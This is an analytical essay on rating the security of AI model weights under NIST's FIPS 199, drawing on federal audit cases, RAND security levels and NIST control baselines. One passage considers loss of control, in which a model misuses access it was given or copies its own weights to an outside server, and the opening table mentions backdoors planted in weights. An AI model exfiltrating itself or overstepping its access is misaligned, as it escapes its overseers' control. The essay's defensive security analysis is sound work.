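| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights (Model 3) | M / H: a thief could use the model to help make a weapon that kills people | M / H: a backdoor planted now could reach customers' computers after launch | L / L: an outage would only delay research |
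| Served weights (Model 2) | M / M: an open model has the same dangerous skills, so theft would mainly hurt the business | M / M: people check the documents before using them | No default / M: customers would lose time and money, but nobody would be in danger |
| Published weights (Model 1) | NA / NA: anyone can download the model | M / M: an altered copy could spread to people who download it later | M / L: several other websites offer the same files |
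| **Whole system** | **High** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The cluster takes the highest adjusted level in each column:

SC storage cluster = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

Its overall level is high. No single model has this category, because the two high levels come from Model 3 and the moderate one from Model 2. A real form would also need rows for encryption keys and routine administrative records.

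A reviewer should check Model 2 most carefully, because its ratings depend on two claims that could easily be wrong. If some customers had connected the model to software that acts on its output unchecked, its integrity level would probably be high. If the developer could not name an open model with the same dangerous skills, its confidentiality level might be high too.

### When a system rates higher than its contents

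The highest level among the information types is sometimes too low for the system. Stine and colleagues describe several reasons to raise it. For model weights, the most important are aggregation, critical function and replacement cost.

Aggregation means that some information is more sensitive together than apart. Suppose a cluster held a model and specialist virology data, each rated moderate for confidentiality. If a thief could train the model on the data and get dangerous help that neither would provide alone, the cluster should be rated high.

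A system may also have a critical function because other systems depend on it. Stine and colleagues give the example of weather information, which is far more important when air traffic controllers use it. Suppose the developer used Model 2 to check Model 3's code for hidden flaws. An intruder who altered Model 2 could make it overlook those flaws, so the system running Model 2 should rate high for integrity, even though customers use the model only to draft documents.

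Replacement cost mainly affects availability. If the cluster held the master copy and every backup of Model 3, its availability level could rise from moderate to high, but its overall level would not change.

The sample form has no separate space for these adjustments, so a developer should add one. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, shows what can happen otherwise. Its staff told auditors that they considered such factors when rating systems. But as TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) reports, they had documented only some of the connections between systems, so the auditors could not verify that they had considered the rest. (An OIG, or office of inspector general, is an agency's internal watchdog.)

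NIST is inconsistent about where to record an increase. In FIPS 199, the power plant's managers rate confidentiality "not applicable" for the sensor data, then raise it for the whole system. On the sample form, they raise the level for the energy information from low to moderate, and the final category is the same. For weights, it is clearer to raise the information type's level when the reason concerns one model, and the system's level when the reason is a combination.

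### Moving the dangerous model

The developer could move Model 3 to a separate system and leave the other two where they are:

SC Model 3 system = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

SC remaining cluster = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

The remaining cluster's overall level drops from high to moderate, although Models 1 and 2 have not changed. Giving Model 1 its own system as well would achieve less, because that system's overall level would still be moderate. Its rating would be {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}, since a system cannot have a "not applicable" level.

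The lower rating is justified only if the two systems are actually separate. A backup service or set of administrator accounts that covers both systems would have to meet the higher rating. If Model 2 also checked Model 3's code, the remaining cluster's integrity rating would return to high. The developer could avoid this by putting a second copy of Model 2 on the Model 3 system and using only that copy for the checks.

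### Who approves the rating

In the process that Stine and colleagues describe for federal agencies, the officials responsible for the mission and the information identify the information types. The system's security officer selects the provisional levels, and the agency's senior security officer joins the group to review them. The chief information officer takes part in the final step. The authorizing official approves the rating and also has the authority to accept responsibility for running the system at a given level of risk.

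An inspector general can criticize the decision but can't change it. VA OIG's *Veterans Data Integration and Federation Enterprise Platform Lacks Sufficient Security Controls* (2022) describes a dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) over a platform for sharing medical records. Staff had approved a high rating, but the department's security software listed the platform as moderate for confidentiality and availability. As a result, 22 controls were missing from a platform holding more than 10 million veteran records.

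The platform's owner defended the moderate levels, arguing that a breach would not affect patients' health or directly harm veterans. The auditors replied that the department had mentioned a possible threat to human life in its own privacy assessment. VA's chief information officer still refused to raise the rating, saying that the decision belonged to him and the authorizing official. He pointed to extra privacy controls, but the auditors found that these did not include the missing high-level controls.

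A private developer has no authorizing official unless it appoints one. That official should have the power to delay a launch or take a model offline, since someone without that power cannot really accept or refuse the risk. That rules out most security managers. The head of the product team has the power but also has a strong interest in launching on time.

In one reasonable arrangement, the security team proposes the rating, using evidence from the staff who test the model's capabilities, and the chief executive or a board committee approves it. The record should include any disagreement from the testers. An outside auditor could do the job of an inspector general, with a right to report to the board. This outside check matters most in a small company, where the same executive may run the product and approve its security.

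### Pressure to rate too low

A system's owner pays for its controls, but much of the harm from a breach may fall on other people, so the owner has a reason to prefer a lower rating. A high rating may also slow an AI developer's researchers and delay revenue from a new model.

The Department of Transportation OIG found, for example, that the air traffic organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never rated any of its systems high until shortly before the audit, although many provided safety-critical services. *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations* reports that the FAA told managers in August 2017 that it was raising 61 systems to high. Many system owners appealed, and 50 of the 61 ended up as high. HSToday's *OIG* reports that the number was 45 by August 2021.

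The audit announcement does not include the owners' reasons, some of which may have been good. But more than four-fifths of the increases remained after the appeals, which suggests that the old ratings were mostly too low.

Raising the ratings did not quickly make the systems secure. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a follow-up audit of the 45 systems, published on April 1, 2026, more than eight years after the FAA announced the change. AVweb's *FAA Audit* reports that the agency had not fully implemented 1,836 of 16,245 required protections, or about 11%. The agency was still managing 15 of the systems under older NIST standards. According to MeriTalk, 38 of the 45 lacked up-to-date documentation for the high-level controls.

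The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. It also said many existing systems would need major modifications or complete replacement, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. A developer could face the same problem if it built a large computing cluster for moderate-impact work and then found that the model on it rated high.

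Rating a system too high also creates unnecessary work. The FAA's requirements average about 360 protections per system, and staff have to document and maintain each one. If a developer applied that many to every test server, its security team would have less time for the machines that hold dangerous models. Researchers might also look for ways around rules that seemed pointless.

Agencies have generally rated only a minority of their systems high. Nextgov's *High-impact federal systems are vulnerable and under constant assault* (2016) reports that GAO counted 912 high-impact systems at 24 agencies, almost 10% of their total. The count is old and doesn't show what share would be right for an AI company, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rate everything high just to be safe.

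### A dispute over help for terrorists

The closest federal parallel to model weights may be a database of hazardous waste shipments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built its e-Manifest system to record the contents, quantity and destination of each shipment, and rated the system low. EPA OIG's *Management Alert* (2018), issued shortly before the launch, argued for a rating of moderate or high because a breach could help terrorists find dangerous chemicals.

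Much of the argument was about information types. The EPA had chosen Pollution Prevention and Control, which has a low provisional confidentiality level. The auditors preferred Inventory Control because, under its special factors, details of hazardous materials warrant a moderate or high level, since they could help terrorists. Both sides agreed that no entry in NIST's catalogue exactly fitted the data. Someone rating model weights would have the same problem.

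*Final Response to the OIG's Management Alert* (Breen, 2018), from the EPA office in charge, then reported that 56 of the wastes overlapped with a Department of Homeland Security list of chemicals that terrorists might want. Only 13 of those appeared at any site in amounts that could exceed the department's screening thresholds for theft or release. There were 68 such sites, or about 0.03% of the 200,000 that would eventually use the system.

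The percentage is a weak argument, because a terrorist needs only one site. A developer would make the same mistake if it rated a model low because very few of its conversations concerned biological weapons. Breen argued more convincingly that the wastes were often diluted or mixed, which would make them less useful to a terrorist. He also compared e-Manifest with a Homeland Security database that was rated moderate and held far more detail, including how companies stored their chemicals.

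The EPA argued that it had already added some moderate-level controls and that it limited what each user could see. Both points describe safeguards, which do not belong in an impact rating. Its point that information on the chemicals was already public elsewhere is legitimate and resembles the argument about equivalent open models.

The rating stayed low. O'Donnell (2020), in *Closeout of Office of Inspector General Report No. 18-P-0217, Management Alert*, accepted that the EPA had consulted Homeland Security, reconsidered the information type and reviewed the rating every year since 2018. The closeout confirmed that the agency had completed the steps it had promised, but did not necessarily endorse the low rating. The case shows that two competent groups can apply FIPS 199 to the same data and disagree by one or two levels. A developer should expect similar disputes over weights and explain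 its reasons in enough detail for an outsider to challenge them.

### Missing and outdated ratings

Some agencies have left systems unrated. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016) found no rating on record for 47 of the 67 systems in the National Archives' main inventory. The auditors' survey of the agency's offices identified 142 systems, more than twice as many as the inventory listed. The agency's main network was rated low in the inventory and moderate in the survey response. At TVA, auditors found that staff had not yet rated 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems.

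These findings show that an organization can have a sound method on paper and still miss many of its systems. They cannot show how common bad ratings are across the government, because inspectors general often choose audits where they suspect a problem.

A rating can also become wrong when the system changes. VA OIG's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) examined a system that records veterans' complaints and contains sensitive personal information. In November 2023, VA moved the system from its own equipment to the cloud and put a different office in charge. Staff gave it a low rating without properly reassessing the privacy risks. VA raised the rating to moderate in March 2025, after the auditors questioned it. The auditors think even moderate may be too low.

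Stine and colleagues say that an agency should revisit a rating at least every three years, or when the system or the work it supports changes significantly. Outside events, such as a new threat, may also require a review. TVA's policy left out the three-year limit. The auditors checked 37 of TVA's ratings and, for five of them, could not confirm that staff had done the review in time.

TVA had put off three of those five reviews because the systems' existing ratings were low. That is a sensible way to handle a backlog if the ratings are correct, but reviews are how an organization checks them. A developer that always reviewed its low-rated models last could miss an old model that had become more dangerous after further training.

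Three years is also a long time for a frontier developer. In 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, had developed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by the start of July, and had released Mythos 5.2 by early November. A developer that rated a model in February 2026 and relied only on the three-year limit would not have to review the rating until February 2029. Annual reviews like the EPA's would be better, but a developer could still produce several new models between them.

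### When to rate again

A developer can rely mainly on specific events to trigger a new rating, with a regular review, perhaps every six months, as a backstop. NIST has not defined what counts as a significant change to a model's weights, so a developer would have to write its own list of such changes.

| Event | What the developer should check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A capability evaluation gives a new result | Whether a thief could now be expected to use the model to kill people | Confidentiality may rise |
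| Further training | Whether the new version has dangerous skills or a hidden change | Confidentiality or integrity may rise |
| A plan to publish the weights | What anyone could do with an unrestricted copy | Confidentiality becomes "not applicable" after release |
| Release of an equivalent open model | Whether it matches the closed model in every dangerous skill | Confidentiality may fall |
| A new use or a new host | Who depends on the model, and what else is on the equipment | Any level may change |

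A model's weights can need a higher rating even though nobody has changed them, because testers may find a better way to get the model to use knowledge it already had. The trigger for revisiting a rating should therefore include new methods of capability evaluation, and the developer should apply them to any older models whose weights are still secret.

Further training needs a more practical threshold, because some developers make many small adjustments for individual customers and could not fully review each one. The developer could let minor versions share the original model's rating, but require a new rating if the training used more than a set amount of computing power or covered a sensitive subject such as virology.

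The review has to happen before a public release. If the confidentiality level is high because a thief could use the model to kill people, publishing the weights would give everyone that ability. An authorized release would not be a loss of confidentiality under FIPS 199, and the standard does not prohibit one. But an executive who approved the release would need to explain why the harm described in the rating was no longer expected.

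When an equivalent open model appears, the developer can wait to lower the rating, since keeping the old one for another month means only some extra expense and inconvenience. The developer should therefore lower a rating only after the approving executive has seen the test results. However, the security team should be able to raise a rating immediately on preliminary evidence, with the executive reviewing the decision afterwards.

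Even raising the rating immediately may be too late if the equipment cannot meet the new requirements. By the time testers discover what the finished model can do, its weights are already on the training cluster, and the FAA's experience suggests that upgrading a working system can take years. Stine and colleagues recommend making the first rating early in a system's development. A developer that expects its next model to cross a weapons threshold should rate the training cluster high before the training run begins.

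## Whether a high rating captures catastrophic misuse

Weights that could help a thief cause mass casualties clearly rate high if the rater counts harm to people outside the developer. NIST defines the high level by a "severe or catastrophic" effect, but the level starts at a single expected death and has no upper limit. A high rating therefore covers catastrophic misuse but doesn't distinguish it from much smaller disasters. It also doesn't specify how strong an attacker the developer needs to stop. Other government scales handle one or both of these problems better, and NIST's rules leave room to add what is missing.

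### Ten deaths and a million deaths

Suppose a developer keeps two closed models on separate systems. A thief could use one, the "hospital model", to shut down hospital computers, and the other, the "pandemic model", to help spread a new disease. The developer expects about ten patients to die in the first case and about a million people in the second.

| | Hospital model | Pandemic model |
|---|---|---|
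| Expected deaths if someone steals it | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Confidentiality level | High | High |
| Overall level of the system | High | High |
| Starting set of controls | High baseline | High baseline |

The expected harm differs by a factor of 100,000, but nothing else in the table changes.

This matters because the same spending on security can be wasteful for one model and a bargain for the other. Say that extra protection, beyond the baseline, would cost $50 million a year for either system and cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to 1%:

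hospital model: 10 deaths × 0.01 = 0.1 deaths prevented a year, at $500 million each

pandemic model: 1,000,000 deaths × 0.01 = 10,000 deaths prevented a year, at $5,000 each

The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs of safety rules. By that measure, the extra protection is worth buying once a theft could be expected to kill more than about 385 people:

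break-even deaths = $50 million ÷ (0.01 × $13 million) ≈ 385

The cost and the chances of theft are invented, and other assumptions would move the break-even point. It would still usually fall within the high level, so the rating would not help find it.

Because the high level has no upper limit, it also makes increases in danger harder to notice. Once a developer's model was rated high for confidentiality, each more dangerous successor would get the same rating. The executive approving the latest model would have to read the written reasons for the rating to learn that the potential harm had grown. The rating is also too common to draw attention by itself, since federal agencies have given it to hundreds of systems.

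### RAND's five security levels

Attacker strength is a separate problem. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five categories by resources and skill. Each of its Security Levels describes defenses that should usually stop operations in the matching category. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

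| Level | Attacker to be stopped | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading government hacking organizations on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
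| SL5 | The most capable governments on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

RAND treats these categories as points on a continuum, so real attackers will often fall between them. The steps are uneven, since the attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 but a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. Top-priority government attackers can also draw on secret techniques and access built up over decades.

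The harm from a breach and the strength of the likely attacker can vary independently, so a "high" rating doesn't translate directly to SL5. An emergency dispatch system may rate high because an outage could kill people, but its most likely attackers are criminals demanding a ransom, so SL3 might be enough. A closed model might rate only moderate for confidentiality because an equally dangerous open model already exists. But a foreign government could still want the closed one for commercial reasons, and stopping that government would take SL4 or SL5.

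RAND's levels also cover only theft and copying of the weights, whereas a system can rate high because of tampering or an outage. A server running a published model for a hospital could be high-impact even though nobody has any reason to steal the weights.

RAND doesn't settle which level a particular model needs, either. In 2024 it called the assessment of large-scale risks from models a nascent field, and suggested that developers might eventually choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk. In later work on protecting training techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as a way to work out what a company would have to do to protect something from a given class of attacker. They leave others to decide what to protect and from whom. For example, they suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its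 techniques if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

A harm rating can help with that decision, but even a very dangerous model does not automatically need SL5. The attackers best able to steal it may not be the ones most likely to use it for mass murder. Suppose that in a given year a terrorist group has a 1% chance of stealing the pandemic model and, if it succeeds, a 5% chance of carrying out an attack with it. A foreign government has a 20% chance of stealing the model but only a 0.1% chance of using it this way:

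terrorist group: 1% × 5% = 0.05% chance of an attack

foreign government: 20% × 0.1% = 0.02% chance of an attack

On these invented numbers, the weaker thief is the greater danger. But the government might fail to protect its stolen copy. If there were a 5% chance that the copy leaked to a group like the terrorists, the government's figure would rise:

foreign government, with leaks: 20% × (0.1% + 5% × 5%) = 0.07% chance of an attack

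The case for the highest security levels depends partly on how well a hostile government would secure any weights it stole, and FIPS 199 gives a rater no reason to consider that.

The choice of security level also affects how a company operates. For training techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reach level 3 while still operating in a recognizably corporate way. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings shielded against leaking electronic signals, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures might not be possible without the government's help. They expect less conflict with daily work for weights, which a company can keep in one place. Even so, choosing between SL3 and SL4 is a major decision for a developer, and a "high" rating is not enough to settle it.

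### Why three levels may have been enough

NIST's choice looks more sensible because FIPS 199 doesn't cover classified information, such as nuclear weapon designs. The government has other labels for such secrets, and reserves "top secret" for information whose disclosure could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

Much of the government's most dangerous information was therefore already handled under other rules when NIST drew up its three levels. A private developer's weights are not, because the president's executive order on classification generally allows officials to classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. So a company could train a model as dangerous as some classified weapons research and still have only low, moderate and high to choose from.

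NIST also intended the rating to be only a first step. Under the standard, organizations use it "in conjunction with vulnerability and threat information" to assess their risk, and they can then add controls for an especially dangerous model through tailoring. Having only three levels also lets agencies report to Congress and the White House in the same terms. The dispute over the Environmental Protection Agency's hazardous waste database suggests that agreeing on a rating can be hard even with three levels.

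This is a good defense of the method if an organization carries out every step. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar in its 2025 rule, which added requirements to its high rating for model weights. The bureau evidently did not think a high rating was sufficient.

The defense is weaker when people receive the rating without the risk assessment behind it. A contract might require a cloud company to protect weights "at the high level", and the company may never see the developer's assessment. A regulator or customer may have the same problem. A private developer also decides for itself how much risk to accept, even though most of the victims of a pandemic would have no connection to it. In these cases, the rating itself has to convey more of the information.

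NIST allows agencies to develop and use "additional security designators" at their discretion, and a company that adopts the standard voluntarily can do the same. A developer could therefore add a designator for catastrophic misuse. It would have to accompany the rating rather than replace it, because NIST accepts only low, moderate and high as impact levels for a system. The developer could write "(confidentiality, HIGH)" and attach the designator, but "(confidentiality, EXTREME)" would not follow the standard.

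### NIST's five-step scale

A developer looking for a ready-made label might start with NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which has five levels of impact and optional scores from 0 to 100.

| Impact | Effect of the event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | 0–4 |
| Low | Limited | 5–20 |
| Moderate | Serious | 21–79 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 80–95 |
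| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | 96–100 |

The scale explicitly covers harm to the organization itself, individuals, other organizations and the nation, so a developer using it would not have to argue about whether harm to outsiders counts. Its examples of harm to the nation include damage to critical infrastructure and national security, which fit model weights well.

The "very high" level is less useful than its name suggests because it requires only *multiple* severe effects. Theft of the hospital model would arguably qualify if it killed ten patients and ruined the developer. The pandemic model would get the same rating. But the guide's scales are only examples, and organizations can adapt them. A developer could define "very high" as more than 10,000 expected deaths and keep the rest of the table.

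SP 800-30 also combines impact with likelihood to give a level of risk. The extra impact level makes a difference in most cases:

| Likelihood of the harmful event | Risk if impact is high | Risk if impact is very high |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Low | Low |

Under the table's last row, a mass-casualty attack that a rater thought very unlikely would get a low risk rating even if it could kill a million people. The table doesn't let an enormous harm make up for a tiny probability, so a developer should multiply probability by harm directly for its most dangerous models.

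The guide is more helpful about attackers, with five-step scales for an adversary's capability, its intent, and how specifically it targets the organization. These scales don't specify budgets or staff numbers as RAND's categories do, but they rate the ability to steal a model separately from the intent to steal it. A developer could use RAND's categories for capability and SP 800-30's scales for intent and targeting.

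This would take little work, since many security teams already know the guide. But the result usually stays in an internal risk assessment, so a developer that wants a cloud company to act on it has to put the impact level in the contract.

### High value assets

The federal government has a separate label, "high value asset," for systems that deserve special attention. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the program's current form in a December 2018 memorandum. An agency can designate a system because the agency needs it for essential functions, because it is critical to the security of civilian agencies as a whole, or because its information is of high value to the government or its adversaries.

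The third of these grounds fits model weights well. It depends on how much an adversary would want the information, which a FIPS 199 harm rating does not directly measure. A model could therefore qualify even if its confidentiality rating were only moderate, as with a closed model that a foreign government wants for commercial reasons.

Agencies list their high value assets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads security assessments of the most important ones. CISA also publishes an overlay, a set of additional and modified controls that agencies can apply on top of their normal baseline. An outside assessment would be especially valuable for a developer because it tests whether the defenses work.

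But the program is for federal agencies. A developer with no federal role could copy the label and use the overlay, but it could not expect CISA to inspect its training cluster routinely. The label is also a yes or no, so the hospital and pandemic models might both have it. And a list of an organization's most valuable systems is useful to a thief, so someone has to protect the list too.

### Nuclear and biological scales

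Nuclear facilities are an obvious comparison for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how far the effects of an accident could reach. Significant effects would be local in Hazard Category 3, but could spread across the site in Category 2 and beyond it in Category 1.

The department uses measured quantities to help assign categories. Each radioactive substance has a threshold for a given category. If a facility holds several substances, analysts divide the amount of each by its threshold and add up the fractions. A facility with 50% of the threshold amount for one substance and 60% for another has a total of 1.1, which is enough for the category. FIPS 199's high-water mark, by contrast, takes the highest impact level and does not add impacts together.

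Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger in a set of weights. The computation used in training is easy to measure, but a small model trained on specialist biology data may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but their scores don't add up like fractions of a threshold, and they can change when someone finds a better way to question the model. Copying the nuclear method would therefore make the ratings look more precise than they are. Grading an event by how far its effects spread would still be useful, because it could distinguish a theft that hurts only the developer from one that endangers a region or the whole world.

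Hazard categories also mainly address accidents. To prevent theft, nuclear regulators use other rules that are a closer match for weights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial facilities, gives its strictest protection to what it calls a formula quantity of material that someone could use in a weapon:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

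The uranium-235 counts only if it is in highly enriched uranium. Two kilograms of plutonium is enough, since 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000. The commission also sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a facility's defenses must defeat. The details are secret. The facility therefore has a measure of what a thief could do with the material and a description of the thief. A developer would have both for its model weights if it combined a harm rating with one of RAND's Security Levels.

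This approach is expensive because it requires good, current intelligence about attackers, which a private company can't gather well on its own. If the government supplied a secret description of the threat, the developer would need cleared staff to read it, and the public would have to trust that the defenses matched the threat.

Biologists similarly distinguish accidents from theft. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health recommend four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, including deadly viruses with no available vaccine or treatment. The level also depends on the work. For example, the agencies recommend level 2 for routine diagnostic work with the anthrax bacterium but level 3 for work with large quantities of it.

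Staff who can only send questions to a model pose less danger than researchers who can retrain it and remove its refusals, even though both groups use the same weights. A scale based on activity would be useful here because it could require stricter isolation for the researchers. However, it would slow research and require many decisions about which activity belongs at which level.

Biosafety levels exist mainly to prevent infections, so they are a poor guide to what a terrorist would want to steal. Anthrax does not require a level 4 laboratory, yet federal rules put it in Tier 1, a separate group of microbes and toxins that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must screen people with access more carefully and add physical barriers. Tier 1 is probably the best precedent for a designation above FIPS 199's high rating, because it is separate from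 the biosafety scale and has its own requirements.

### A proposed hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline that appears to date from November 2026, says AI has "no common measuring stick". It calls for a common scale designed for AI and modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The outline lists no author, sponsor or bill number, so its connection to Congress is unconfirmed.

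Under the outline, NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would set the AI hazard levels with the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires and a plan for carrying them out. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would then check that the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse.

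The outline has no draft levels or numerical thresholds, so nobody can yet use it to rate a model. If the agencies produced a good scale, it would add levels designed for catastrophic harm and a link between each level and specific AI safeguards, both of which FIPS 199 lacks. Developers would also have less freedom to decide how dangerous their own models are. A hazard level would not necessarily specify which attacker to defend against, but the agencies could do that in the safeguards, for instance by requiring SL4 above a certain level.

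The analogy with nuclear and biological hazards could mislead the drafters, though, if they copied only the hazard categories and biosafety levels, which were built largely for accidents. The rules on weapons material and Tier 1 microbes are better models for stolen weights. Loss of control needs separate treatment because a model that misused access its developer had given it might not cause any breach that FIPS 199 would recognize, although one that copied its own weights to an outside server would cause something close to a theft. A single level for all of these dangers might send money to the wrong safeguards.

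Six months is also a short time for this work. The agencies can use real incidents to help check their levels for cyberattacks, but they have no mass-casualty attack with stolen weights to learn from, so the levels for biological weapons would depend more on laboratory tests and expert judgment. Giving examiners full access would also increase the risk of theft, because each additional person with access gives a thief another possible way to reach the weights. The government could limit that risk by letting examiners test the model on the developer's machines without being able to copy it.

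Congress has more developed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None has the outline's title, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. That regulator would need a way to decide which models were dangerous enough to block, and a common hazard scale could help.

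The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, had a simpler test. It defined a catastrophic risk by the same thresholds as the Illinois safety act (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage) but expressly included risks from a developer's *storage* of a model. A company could therefore create a catastrophic risk just by keeping dangerous weights it never released, which is the situation a confidentiality rating has to address.

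A threshold of 50 casualties would separate the hospital model, with ten expected deaths, from the pandemic model. It would be easy to add to a FIPS 199 rating and easy for outsiders to understand. But it would only raise the ceiling, since a model that could kill 60 people would get the same mark as one that could kill a million.

### Adding a mark to the rating

A developer could do better without a new law by keeping the standard FIPS 199 category and adding a misuse band and a RAND level. The bands below are one possibility. The threshold of 50 is the figure in the legislation, applied here only to deaths, and the threshold of 10,000 is arbitrary.

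| Misuse band | Deaths in the attack that a thief could carry out |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 50 |
| B | 51 to 10,000 |
| C | More than 10,000 |

The record for the pandemic model might then be:

SC pandemic model = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

Misuse band: C

Attacker to stop: SL4 now, SL5 when the new data center opens

The bands are wide because testers will seldom know whether an attack would kill 2,000 people or 5,000, but they should usually be able to tell a local disaster from a pandemic. The developer should record its estimate of the probability separately, because a remote chance of a pandemic and a near-certain smaller attack could have the same expected number of deaths.

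The mark, like the rating, should follow the weights. A storage cluster would take the highest band and the highest RAND level of any model on it. A cloud company would have to agree to the mark before it received a copy of the weights, because its staff could not look up what "band C" required in FIPS 199.

The developer needs to justify the RAND level separately in writing, since the band doesn't determine it. A band B model that several governments want may need SL5, while a band C model that is nearly obsolete and about to be deleted might not justify building a new facility. The developer would also have to report any difference between the level it needs and the level it has. If the pandemic model needs SL5 and the company has reached only SL3, putting "SL3" on the form would hide the problem from the executive who has to decide whether to keep the model.

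Publishing the mark would help outsiders judge whether the developer was taking enough care, but thieves could also use it to identify the model most worth stealing. One compromise is to publish the band definitions and the number of models in each band, and show each model's mark only to auditors, hosting companies and the government.

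## Choosing the starting set of controls

A system's rating alone determines its starting controls. A high-impact system gets NIST's high baseline, which contains 370 controls and enhancements. NIST built that list without assuming threats from disloyal employees or a foreign government's hackers, so a developer of frontier weights will need more controls. The baseline also includes many controls against outages, even for systems where an outage would do little harm. NIST is writing guidance on applying its controls to AI, but its plans so far start from the moderate baseline.

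### From an overall level to a baseline

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), better known as FIPS 200, links ratings to controls. It sets broad requirements in seventeen areas, such as access control, staff training and incident response. Organizations outside the federal government can also use the list. Clayton State University's *FIPS 200*, for example, explains that the university concentrates on the same seventeen areas when it writes its own policies.

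The requirements are too general to act on directly, so agencies meet them with specific controls from NIST's catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, has a baseline for each overall level. Because of the high-water mark, a system that is high on any one objective gets the high baseline. Each baseline includes everything in the lower ones.

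| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Added to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | – |
| Moderate | 287 | 138 |
| High | 370 | 83 |

An enhancement strengthens a basic control. In NIST's numbering, AC-2 is the second control in the access control family, and AC-2(12) is its twelfth enhancement.

These numbers date from 2020 but are still current. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure. NIST added a total of three controls and enhancements but did not change the baselines.

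In the earlier example of a developer with three models, the storage cluster rated high overall, so it would start with all 370 controls. If the developer moved the dangerous Model 3 to a separate system, the remaining cluster would drop to moderate and start with 287.

### What the high baseline adds

A developer gets a good deal of protection from the moderate baseline. It includes encryption of stored data, separation of duties, and least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. It also includes integrity checks, which could reveal that someone had swapped a weight file. Six of the 83 items that appear only at the high level are particularly useful for weights:

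| Control | What the organization has to do | Use in protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(4), flow control of encrypted information | Stop encrypted data from bypassing its checks on traffic, for example by decrypting or blocking it | A thief could otherwise encrypt the weights to hide them on the way out |
| AC-6(3), network access to privileged commands | Allow administrators' commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, and record the reasons | A stolen administrator password becomes less useful from a distance |
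| CA-8, penetration testing | Have testers try to break into the system | Testers may find a route to the weights that the developer's inventory missed |
| SA-21, developer screening | Vet the people or companies that build chosen systems or components | An engineer could hide a way to copy the weights in the software that loads them |
| SC-7(21), isolation of system components | Put barriers around chosen parts of the system | An intruder on an ordinary research machine has a harder time reaching the weights |
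| SI-4(20), privileged users | Monitor people with special access more closely | These users may be able to copy a whole model |

NIST leaves many details for the organization to fill in. For instance, the penetration testing control does not set how often to test, and the isolation control does not list which components to isolate. Two developers could both meet the high baseline even if one tests its inference servers every month and the other every two years. The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of a system's security.

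Some controls in the high baseline also need interpretation before they help protect weights. SI-7(15) requires an organization to use cryptography to confirm that chosen software is genuine before installing it. A weight file is arguably data rather than software, so a developer could follow the wording without checking its models. The developer would do better to run the same check on a model before loading it.

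### Insiders and government hackers

The baselines have to suit many different organizations, so NIST lists the working assumptions behind them:

- Information remains useful for a relatively long time, such as days or weeks.
- Each system has more than one user, either at once or in turn.
- Some information on a system has to be kept from other people who are authorized to use that system.
- Systems are general purpose and connected to networks.
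- The organization has the structure, resources and infrastructure to carry out the controls.

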